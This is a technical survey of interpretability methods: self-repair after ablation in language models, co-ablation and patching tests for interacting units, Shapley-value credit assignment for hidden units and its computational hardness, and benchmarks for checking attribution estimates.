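Self-repair is a change in later components that offsets an ablation. Wang and colleagues found it when they knocked out the three Name Mover heads and the IOI score hardly fell. They searched again for heads that directly affected the output, and called the eight with the strongest effects Backup Name Movers. Four of these behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and two mostly copy the subject. The researchers suspected that training with dropout had made the network tolerant of missing parts.

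McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour, which they called the Hydra effect, in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. They ablated each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its direct effect, while most other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

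These two responses are different mechanisms. In one, a component starts to help. In the other, a component does less harm. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements on IOI show both:

| Head | Role in the published circuit | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the Name Movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | Backup Name Mover | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| L11H2 | Backup Name Mover | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.11 | Within 0.02 of 0.11 |
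| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.25 | 0.27 |

The largest change is in L10H7, which isn't one of the backup heads. As with L10H10, the effects of two other backup heads, L10H1 and L9H0, hardly depend on the Name Movers.

### Evidence for several mechanisms

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual attention heads on ordinary text instead of on one narrow task. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

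Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but its size varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation and identified two mechanisms.

The first is normalization. Ablating a head often shrinks the final residual stream, so the number that divides the stream before the logits falls from S to S′, and everything that remains counts for more. When no other component responds, the change in the logit is

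(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization typically offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but they treat this as a rough guide because they had to cap extreme values.

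The second mechanism, anti-erasure, involves hidden units. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the unit that compensated most, out of the 11,008 in the last MLP block, often offset at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect. Different units did this on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no unit was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

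Rushing and Nanda also suggest a more speculative reason for backup heads. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it also signals that it is done. If that head is missing, a later head's input still prompts it to do the job. As evidence, they gave the backup heads in IOI the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. However, some basic types of head don't seem to have backups, which counts against the idea.

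### A fixed counterweight

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, from October 2026, argues that self-repair does have a single explanation. It proposes that certain later units already oppose a signal in the intact model and oppose it less when the signal weakens, and that nothing switches on in response to damage. An ordinary ablation shows the response at only one level of the signal, so it can't distinguish weakening opposition from a mechanism that switches on. The experiments therefore vary the level.

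Four language models with seven to nine billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two hidden units, called the core, carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set each core unit's activation to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2

Here m is the average of the unit's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. At a dose of λ = 1, the activation is unchanged. At λ = 0, it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it has its value from the partner statement. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later unit supported the correct verdict and fitted an affine law, a straight line with an intercept:

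E(λ) = own + γλ

A unit is a counterweight if its slope γ is negative, so that it opposes the core's signal, and a relay if γ is positive, so that it passes the signal on. One unit in Qwen2.5-7B has an intercept of −1.78 and a slope of −1.16 on true statements. It opposes the correct verdict by 2.94 in the intact model and by 1.78 when the core's signal is gone. This drop of 1.16 looks like repair, but the unit follows the same line in both cases.

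The researchers tested 81 downstream directions (hidden units and fixed directions in the outputs of heads and MLP blocks). They found a slope reliably different from zero in 68, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the effects at ½ and −½, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Couplings were usually stronger where a direction's input weights lined up with the core's output weights (rank correlation 0.73), so the weights alone give some indication of which units interact.

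The account also fits much of IOI. With two Name Movers as the core, seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all as counterweights. L10H7, the Negative Name Mover with the largest change in the table above, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13. The other Negative Name Mover, L11H10, had a curved response that became almost straight when the researchers controlled L10H7 along with the core.

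Variation in dose may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed. Replacing a head with its average activation gives a different λ on each prompt. For one Name Mover, λ fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of prompt pairs, compared with 8 per cent for another.

### Weighing the two accounts

The dose experiments show that most of these directions respond to small reductions in the signal, not only when a component fails. The evidence that the responses are linear is weaker. A quadratic curve fitted the held-out doses much better than a straight line did, with a chi-squared misfit of 1,188 instead of 7,501, although the curvature was small. The responses also level off beyond λ = −1. The count of 68 doesn't depend on linearity, because it is based on the slopes differing from zero.

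A gradual response can produce a backup that seems inactive. If a unit's intercept is 0.3 and its slope is −0.3, its effect is 0 in the intact model and 0.3 when the signal is gone.

However, a counterweight can't explain every case of self-repair. In Pythia-160M, no attention head or MLP block comes after the last layer's heads, so only the final normalization can respond when one of them is removed. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair there, and setting one of these heads to zero could raise the correct logit even when the head's direct effect was positive.

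*Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports that normalization explains at most 4.5 per cent of the repair it examined. This doesn't conflict with the earlier estimate of 30 per cent, because the lower figure comes from three selected units in experiments that replaced a signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as deletion does. The researchers also used a single task and chose their 81 directions because the outputs were linked to words such as "true" and "false". Counterweights probably explain much of the compensation by later units, including anti-erasure, while normalization adds an amount that depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda advise reducing that amount by avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization divisor fixed.

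### Removing the main circuit first

A fully redundant unit can look like an irrelevant one. On the clean input of the running example, h2's gradient and ablation effect are both zero, as they would be for a unit with no connection to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) proves that no score based only on a unit's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect can always distinguish redundant units from irrelevant ones.

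Its method, CoAx, starts from a known set of important components, S. For each other component u, the experimenter measures the effect of ablating u twice, with S in place and with S already ablated:

growth(u) = size of effect without S − size of effect with S

Components with the greatest growth are the likely backups. If S is h1 and size is measured by the change in y, h2 has a growth of 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 and h3 has a growth of 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. For language models, the method measures size by the variance of the changes in all the logits, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model, so the experimenter doesn't have to specify the right answer.

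Comparing the two effects gives the sum of all the interactions between u and the components of S, but not the separate terms. With three Name Movers in S, the sum includes interactions in three pairs, three triples and one group of four.

The researchers tested CoAx on IOI by ablating the three Name Movers and ranking the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head:

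| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Individual ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP* with GradDrop in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect without the Name Movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (CoAx) | 0.941 |
| Growth in the AtP* estimate | 0.938 |
| Growth in direct effect on the two names | 0.971 |

The last ranking did best partly because it resembles the way Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads. Unlike CoAx, it also requires knowing which answers to compare.

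The result depended on removing the Name Movers in particular. Removing 16 other sets of three heads instead lowered the AUC to 0.40, slightly worse than chance, even though these sets matched the Name Movers in depth and in how much their removal changed the output. Holding the normalization divisors fixed raised CoAx's AUC to 0.983, so normalization was not the source of its success.

The researchers also prevented the suspected backups from responding. After ablating the Name Movers, they held CoAx's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the IOI score by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight published backups and an average of 0.27 for eight random heads.

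Another test measured incompleteness, the difference between how a circuit and the full model respond to losing the same components. Adding CoAx's eight heads to the main circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Heads chosen only for their effect after the Name Movers were removed reduced it further, to 0.18, but ablating them matched the effect of ablating the published backup heads less closely than ablating CoAx's heads did. A low incompleteness score therefore doesn't show that a method has found the right heads.

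The evidence beyond IOI's backup heads is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, growth had a positive rank correlation with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, CoAx's additions to a circuit beat random additions every time, and beat a stronger alternative, adding more heads of the same type, on five.

For each prompt, CoAx takes two forward passes per candidate, plus two that all candidates share. With 48 prompts, ranking all the heads took 5.7 seconds in GPT-2 small and six minutes in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama has 448 times as many hidden units as heads, so scoring every unit at the same rate would take about 45 hours. A faster way to start, suggested by the AtP* row in the table, is to compute gradient estimates with and without the main circuit and then measure the units whose estimates grow most.

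### Interactions that single-site patching misses

An explanation may reuse a head's measured effect to predict what happens after an earlier head changes. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show why patching one site at a time often can't test that prediction, where a site is any place an experimenter can replace an activation.

Suppose site A has a clean activation of a = 1 and feeds site B, which computes b = 0.5a. Patching A lets B recompute, so the network stays on the line b = 0.5a. Patching B leaves A alone, so the network stays on the line a = 1. Single-site patching never leaves these two lines, which the paper calls arms. The product

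g = (a − 1)(b − 0.5a)

is zero on both arms. The formulas y = a + b and y = a + b + 10g therefore agree in every single-site experiment. If the experimenter sets a to 0 while holding b at its clean value of 0.5, the first formula gives 0.5 and the second gives −4.5.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single-site patching leaves undetermined when every connection is affine. A polynomial of degree three or less in two variables has ten coefficients, but the two arms provide only seven independent constraints, leaving three dimensions, or 30 per cent, undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, so 71.4 per cent of the dimensions are undetermined.

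Which interactions can be hidden also depends on the type of connection between the sites. A hidden interaction can have degree two if the connection is affine, but must have at least degree five if the connection is one of the normalization functions the paper analyses. No polynomial interaction can be completely hidden with the paper's softmax and gated connections. These results assume that the connections are idealized and that experimenters can set every value along each arm.

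In real models, the recorded states scatter around the arms, so an interaction can be visible but hard to detect. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention-layer outputs. They asked how visible the interaction corresponding to g would be if it existed. In 171 runs, its mean square was more than ten times as large under joint patching as under single-site patching. In 180 runs, joint patching's advantage was greater for this interaction than for 95 per cent of randomly chosen ones. The analysis doesn't show that the models contain such interactions.

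### The four-point test

To find out whether B's effect changes when A does, an experimenter can measure it directly. Let Y(u, v) be the score with A held at u and B held at v, and let 0 stand for a site's clean output. The four-point contrast is

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

This contrast is B's effect after A has changed, minus B's effect before. Single-site patching supplies the last two scores, so the test takes two extra runs for each combination of u and v. In the running example, the contrast for ablating both h1 and h2 is 0.3 − 0.7 − 1.3 + 1.3 = −0.4, which is two thirds the size of h1's individual effect, so reusing the individual effect would cause a large error.

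Kadu and colleagues applied the test to pairs of S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, with 256 combinations in each run. In the median run, changing the S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover head's effect by 2.62 per cent of its typical size (root mean square over the combinations). Some combinations produced larger changes, and the median of the largest changes was 17.4 per cent. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates. The researchers couldn't establish whether the change was larger than for unrelated heads, because most of the changes for those heads were too close to numerical noise.

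The small contrast shows only that the rest of the network combines the two heads' outputs almost additively. This doesn't mean the heads work independently, because S-Inhibition heads act mainly by changing where the Name Movers attend, and the test blocks that effect by fixing the Name Mover's output.

The four-point contrast and the cross-interaction can therefore differ in magnitude when A feeds B. Suppose B copies A, and the score equals B's activation, which is 1. Ablating A, B or both lowers the score by 1, so the cross-interaction is −1. But changing A while holding B fixed has no effect, so the contrast is zero. The results differ because only the cross-interaction includes A's influence through B. When neither site feeds the other, as with h1 and h2, the two measures differ only in sign.

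### Choosing which pairs to test

Testing pairs of units matters when a conclusion concerns several units, such as a prediction of what removing a group will do or a claim that a unit is dispensable, and when someone reuses a unit's measured effect after changing another part of the network. It isn't necessary for reporting only the effect of changing one unit on given inputs.

The first step is to ablate the whole group and compare the effect with the sum of the individual effects. In the running example, ablating h1 and h2 together has an effect of 1.0, but their individual effects sum to 0.6, so the two units interact. If the two numbers match, positive and negative interactions may still have cancelled, so it helps to repeat the comparison on a few smaller groups.

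Testing every pair of attention heads is feasible in a small model like GPT-2 small, which has 10,296 pairs. A single layer of hidden units in Llama 3.1 8B has about 103 million pairs, so the experimenter needs a shortlist. A shortlist of 20 units has 190 pairs. Good candidates are units with large individual effects, units whose effects grow after the main circuit is removed, and units whose input weights line up with the output weights of an important unit.

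A unit's single-component interaction (INT) is not enough to identify which other units it interacts with. In IOI, L10H10 has an INT of −0.37 but almost no interaction with the Name Movers, while L10H2 has an INT of only −0.07 but a cross-interaction of 0.26 with them.

Testing units in pairs can also miss larger redundant groups. If y = min(1, h1 + h2 + h3) and all three activations are 1, ablating any one or two units leaves y at 1, but ablating all three lowers it to 0. Wang and colleagues searched for larger groups by adding one head at a time, each time choosing the one that most increased the difference between how their circuit and the full model responded to the group's removal. The circuit had appeared complete when they removed random groups or whole classes of heads, but the search found groups whose removal left the circuit's and the model's scores as much as 3.09 apart, or 87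 per cent of the model's original score.

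## Dividing credit among units with Shapley values

When units are redundant, ablating each one alone gives them too little credit. In the running example, the individual ablation effects of h1 and h2 sum to 0.6, although removing both lowers the score by 1.0. The Shapley value divides the whole joint effect among the units by averaging each unit's effect over every possible order of adding the units to the network. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in the 1950s as a fair way to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players.

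### Every order of addition

Here the players are hidden units. A coalition S is a set of units that run normally while the experimenter ablates all the others, and v(S) is the output score of the resulting network. With n units in total, the Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every coalition S that doesn't contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the units of S come before i. The second is the marginal effect of adding unit i to S.

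The running example, y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3, has six possible orders. With zero ablation, the marginal effects are:

| Order of addition | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| h1, h3, h2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| h3, h1, h2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| h2, h1, h3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| h2, h3, h1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| h3, h2, h1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | **0.8** | **0.2** | **0.3** |

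If h1 comes before h2, it reaches the cap alone and h2 adds nothing. If h2 comes first, it adds 0.4 and h1 adds the remaining 0.6. The three Shapley values sum to 1.3, the whole score. Integrated gradients also totaled 1.3 but split it into 0.714, 0.286 and 0.3, because that method raises all the units together instead of adding them one at a time.

### The axioms

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values to the channels of image classifiers. They justify the formula by the properties that a fair division should have:

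| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The values sum to the score of the full network minus the score with every unit ablated | The units' credits account for the whole difference |
| Zero contribution | A unit that never changes the score of any coalition gets 0 | A disconnected unit gets 0, but h2 does not, although ablating it alone has no effect |
| Symmetry | Two units with the same effect on every coalition get equal values | Exact duplicates share credit equally |
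| Additivity | The values for the sum of two scores are the sums of the values for each | An experimenter can compute values prompt by prompt and average them |

Ghorbani and Zou suggest that, because Shapley values are additive, hospitals that can't share patient data could each compute the units' values on their own patients and then combine the results.

The Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies all four axioms. The proof splits the score into pieces, each of which appears only when every unit in a particular set is present. In the running example, the pieces are 1 for h1, 0.4 for h2, 0.3 for h3, and −0.4 for h1 and h2 together. Units outside a piece's set get none of it, by the zero contribution axiom. Units inside the set split it equally, by symmetry and efficiency. Each unit's credit is the sum of its shares, by additivity, so h1 gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and h2 gets 0.4 − 0.2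 = 0.2.

The axioms determine the formula only after the experimenter has chosen the units, the output score and the replacement value.

### Sampling orders

Evaluating all 2ⁿ coalitions is only feasible for small groups of units. The usual alternative is to put the units in a random order, remove them from the full network one at a time and record how much the score changes at each step. One order gives one marginal effect for every unit and takes n runs in addition to the run with the full network. Averaging a unit's marginal effects over random orders gives an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. In the running example, the marginal effect of h1 is 1.0 in half of the orders and 0.6 in the other half, so an estimate from 100 random orders would have a standard error of 0.02.

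Guaranteeing accuracy for every unit in a large network takes far more runs. If we sample orders of the units instead of inputs, the earlier calculation from Hoeffding's inequality again gives 103 million runs for 10,000 units, but now for a single input.

Ghorbani and Zou use two shortcuts, one of which is truncation. Their main network was Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 channels, and they removed channels by fixing them at their mean outputs. Removing about 10 per cent of the channels at random destroyed the network's accuracy. Their algorithm therefore stops going through an order once accuracy falls below a threshold and counts the remaining marginal effects as zero, which makes the computation about ten times faster.

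The other shortcut treats the search for the most important channels as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying slot machines in as few plays as possible. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each channel's value. It continues sampling only the channels whose interval contains the current 100th-highest value, because the others are already clearly inside or outside the top 100. On SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier with 2,976 channels, the method needed 8.7 per cent as many samples as sampling every channel until its estimate was accurate. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.988.

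For Inception-v3, the algorithm used 3,000 orders and usually stopped before removing 1,500 channels. This required roughly 4.5 million evaluations on 128 images each and took 21 hours on 100 machines.

### Removing the highest-ranked channels

Removing the ten channels with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random channels had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou also compared their method with conductance, which uses gradients:

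| Test | Shapley values | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Channels removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance | 30 | About 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 20 channels | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy of a face classifier after removing harmful channels | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after removing channels that an attack exploits | 67% | 53.2% |

The face classifier was a SqueezeNet trained to label gender. On a test set balanced by gender and race, its accuracy was 84.9 per cent overall but 54.7 per cent for black women. Removing the channels with the most negative values raised the accuracy for black women to 81.9 per cent without retraining. In the last test, an attacker changed images slightly so that Inception-v3 would give them a chosen wrong label. Removing 16 channels cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge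 that a new attack designed for the modified network would still work.

The setup of these comparisons favours Shapley values in some respects. For the overall ranking, Ghorbani and Zou used 25,000 images for the Shapley values but averaged conductance over only 100. Conductance took 19 hours, so they describe the two methods as similar in computing time, but they computed conductance separately for each channel. One backward pass gives the gradients for all channels, so 100 images with 50 integration steps each should need only about 5,000 passes.

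They also report that Shapley values identified class-specific channels better than individual ablation did. However, they computed the scores from only 25 images per class, so accuracy could change only in steps of 4 percentage points. Removing one channel would often have left accuracy unchanged, even if it made the network less confident.

Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, use the same estimator to stop a network from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. After each task, they freeze the weights of the channels with the highest values and leave the others free to change. On ten tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, their method averaged 79.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.0 per cent for an earlier method that also freezes part of the network after each task. This comparison doesn't show whether a simpler ranking,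 such as by the effect of ablating each channel individually, would have worked as well.

### From small digit classifiers to Mixtral

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values for individual hidden units using a method they call multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis (MSA). Their networks classified MNIST digits and had a single hidden layer of up to 200 units. They ablated units by setting them to zero.

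They found that regularization, a penalty on large weights during training, concentrates a network's function in fewer units. They trained 200-unit networks with an L1 penalty (on the weights' absolute sizes), an L2 penalty (on their squares) and no penalty, ten times each. Removing the 40 units with the highest Shapley values reduced the regularized networks' accuracy to chance, but left the unregularized networks at about 50 per cent accuracy. Removing the other 160 units did not lower the regularized networks' accuracy, but slightly lowered that of the unregularized ones.

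To measure this concentration, Dixit and colleagues square each unit's Shapley value and divide by the sum of the squares to get a share pᵢ. The index of distributed computation is

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

The index is 1 if all n units have values of equal size and 0 if one unit has all the credit. It is 0.51 for the running example, which has values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3. The index fell as the digit classifiers got wider, and fell further with regularization. Larger networks therefore had more units that contributed little, especially when training penalized large weights.

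In unregularized networks with up to about 50 hidden units, roughly the number needed for the task, the correlation between the size of a unit's weights and its value was close to zero. Under L1 regularization, the correlation was high at every width.

For a large model, Dixit and colleagues chose Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer contains eight experts, which are separate blocks of units, and the model selects two of them for each token. They treated the 256 experts as the players, rather than individual hidden units. They sampled 1,000 orders of the experts and measured performance on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. This took just under nine days on one graphics processor.

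One expert in the first layer had by far the highest value in that layer. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 per cent from 87.8 per cent, whereas removing the layer's other seven experts made little difference. The values also predicted which experts mattered on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the researchers hadn't used to compute them. The intact model solved about 65 per cent of these problems. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic lowered accuracy by 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single high-value expert. Removing the 40 experts with the highest values reduced accuracy to zero.

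Applying the method to individual units in a language model would take much longer. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,792 times as many hidden units as Mixtral has experts. If each evaluation took the same amount of time, 1,000 orders would take more than 40 years.

### Hardness for inputs and for hidden units

Most theorems about the difficulty of computing Shapley values concern SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a popular method that treats a model's input features as the players. The method replaces each feature outside the coalition with a reference value or with values drawn from other data. Computing SHAP values exactly is #P-hard for neural networks in general, as Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP*.

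Computing Shapley values is hard even in the simplest version, where each missing feature takes one fixed value. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues prove this for networks with sigmoid units in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), using a network that imitates a weighted vote. Each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A player is a dummy if it never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Deciding whether a player is a dummy is coNP-complete, and the player's Shapley value in the network would be enough to decide it.

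We can build the same vote directly from hidden units. Let each unit in a layer have an activation equal to its number of votes, let s be the sum of these activations, and let q be the quota. The output

ReLU(s − q + 1) − ReLU(s − q)

is 1 if s is at least q and 0 otherwise, as long as all the numbers are whole. With activations of 4, 4 and 1 and a quota of 8, for example, the third unit is a dummy. Under zero ablation, a unit's Shapley value is zero exactly when the unit is a dummy. Deciding whether a hidden unit deserves any credit at all is therefore coNP-hard.

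Other hardness results for fixed reference values carry over to hidden units similarly, because we can add a hidden layer that copies the inputs and treat the copies as the players. These arguments cover only players in a single layer. Hardness for players from several layers needs a separate proof, because ablating an early unit also changes the activations of later ones.

Algorithms that compute Shapley values for input features can also be applied to hidden units, by treating a hidden layer's activations as the inputs to the rest of the network. This works for one layer at a time, as long as the rest of the network has the structure the algorithm requires.

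### Narrow networks and other tractable cases

The vote is easy to analyze when each unit has few votes. Coalitions with the same size and vote total are interchangeable, so an algorithm can count them in groups instead of listing them. With 100 units and activations of at most 10, there are about 100,000 combinations of size and total, compared with 1.3 × 10³⁰ coalitions.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove that exact Shapley values for binarized networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1, take polynomial time to compute if the network's width is fixed, however deep it is. If the width can grow, the problem is hard even at constant depth. Similar reasoning helps explain this result. Each first-layer unit depends only on how many of its inputs match its weights, and all later layers depend only on the first, so an algorithm can group coalitions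 by these counts. With 100 inputs and three first-layer units, there are at most 101³ combinations of counts, or about a million, but with 100 first-layer units that limit rises to 101¹⁰⁰.

The proof converts the network into a tensor train, a chain of small tables that together encode the output for every possible input. Exact Shapley values for a tensor train can be computed in polynomial time, and the computation parallelizes well. Exact values are also tractable for linear models, single decision trees and regression models that add up many trees, but not for classifiers that take a vote among many trees, which fits with the difficulty of the weighted vote. None of these results covers a standard language model, whose layers have thousands of units and continuous activations.

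### Provable bounds

Verified SHAP computes lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to contain the exact value, using the branch-and-bound approach of neural network verifiers. It divides the coalitions into groups according to which players they include or exclude, and bounds the marginal effect within each group. If a group fixes the status of s players and includes r of them, the total weight of its coalitions in the Shapley formula is

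r! (s − r)! / (s + 1)!

The weighted sum of the groups' lower bounds is a lower bound on the Shapley value, and the weighted sum of their upper bounds is an upper bound. In the running example, the marginal effect of h1 is between 0.6 and 1 across all coalitions, so its Shapley value is too. Splitting the coalitions by whether they include h2 gives two groups, each with a weight of ½. The marginal effect is always 0.6 in one group and always 1 in the other, so the Shapley value is 0.8. Splitting on h3 is unnecessary because h3 doesn't change h1's marginal effect.

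Boetius and colleagues tested the method on small networks with input features as players. The table gives median times over ten inputs. "Within 10%" means that the midpoint of the bounds differed from the exact value by at most 10 per cent of the network's output, and a dash means that the run exceeded ten minutes or the available memory.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden units | Listing all coalitions | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
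|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 8 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Cars | 25 | 64 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 64 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 64 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 64 | – | 13 s | – | – |

A margin of 10 per cent is wide when there are many players. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would get 1.7 per cent, so the bounds might not show whether a feature's value is positive. For one sonar input, the margin narrowed to 1.13 per cent after 400 seconds. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, the method produced no useful bounds.

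The difficulty depends on more than the number of players. Boetius and colleagues divided MNIST images into 64 blocks, which gives more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, yet the method computed exact values for a classifier in 34 seconds. Many of these coalitions produced the same output, so the method could handle them in large groups. On the mushroom data, the running time grew only in proportion to network size, up to 32,768 hidden units. Those networks probably all learned similar rules, so a larger network on a harder task could take much longer.

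The same method could bound the values of a few dozen hidden units in one layer of a small network. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B is far beyond the sizes tested.

### Redundancy, damage and prediction

The main argument for Shapley values is that they give credit to redundant units. In the earlier example of three interchangeable units, y = min(1, h1 + h2 + h3), each has a Shapley value of ⅓, although removing any one or two of them has no effect. But sharing credit can make a mechanism hard to find. If a hundred units are interchangeable, each gets a hundredth of the credit, and all of them may rank below a minor unit that has no backup.

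A more serious objection is that most of the average comes from heavily damaged networks, which never occur in use. A unit is equally likely to come at any position in a random order, so about half of its marginal effects are measured in networks missing at least half of the other units. When the score is accuracy, these networks add little to the average, because accuracy can't fall much further once a network has stopped working. In Inception-v3, which stops working after losing about a tenth of its channels, a channel's Shapley value is roughly a tenth of its average effect in networks that still work. When the score is a logit difference, heavily damaged networks can still affect the average, because the logit difference can keep changing in a network that can no longer do the task.

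Suppose the running example had an extra term, ReLU(h3 − 5h1 − 5h2). On the clean input, this term is zero in the intact network and after the removal of any single unit. It equals 1 only when h1 and h2 are both removed and h3 is kept. Adding it would change the Shapley values of h1, h2 and h3 from 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.63, 0.03 and 0.63. The credit for h3 would more than double because of a term that is active only when two other units are removed.

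A positive Shapley value also does not predict the effect of removing that unit alone. The value of h2 is 0.2, but removing it changes nothing. In general, a unit's Shapley value equals its individual ablation effect plus an equal share of every cross-interaction it takes part in. For h2, the ablation effect is 0 and the share is 0.4/2, which gives 0.2.

A value of zero can also mislead. Ghorbani and Zou describe two units that improve performance only when both are present or both are absent. Suppose the score is 1 in those two cases and 0 when only one unit is present. The score is then the same with both units as with neither, so there is no difference to divide between them. Both get a Shapley value of zero, even though removing either one from the full network lowers the score from 1 to 0.

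Shapley values are easier to interpret when the players are a small group of units and the rest of the network stays intact. The values then divide the measured effect of ablating the group among its units, and no coalition is missing more than a few units. For ten units, the exact calculation takes 1,024 runs per input, or about a second at 1,000 runs per second. For 20 units, it takes about 17 minutes.

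## Testing estimates against known answers

An estimate of a unit's effect can look plausible and still be wrong, so researchers check their methods against answers they trust more. They use three standards, each of which can expose different mistakes:

| Standard | Source of the answer | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive measurement | Running the intervention on every unit of the same model | The estimates match the effects of that intervention | What another replacement value would show, and how units act together |
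| Known circuit | A network that someone built or trained to contain a chosen circuit | The method can find that circuit | Whether the method works on ordinary trained networks |
| Faithfulness | The full model's own output | The top-ranked components reproduce the behaviour | Whether each unit's estimate is right, and whether another circuit would do as well |

### Measuring every unit

In a small model, or a single layer of a larger one, an experimenter can patch every unit and compare the measured effects with the estimates. Three measures of agreement are common:

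- **Mean absolute error** is the average size of the difference between an estimate and the measured effect.
- **Rank correlation** shows how well the two orderings agree. With n units and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where d is the difference between a unit's two ranks.
- **Recall of the top k** is the share of the k units with the largest measured effects that are also among the k largest estimates.

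These measures can disagree about which method is best. Suppose that six units have the effects in the second column, and that three methods estimate them:

| Unit | Measured effect | Method P | Method Q | Method R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
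| F | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| **Recall of the top two** | | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

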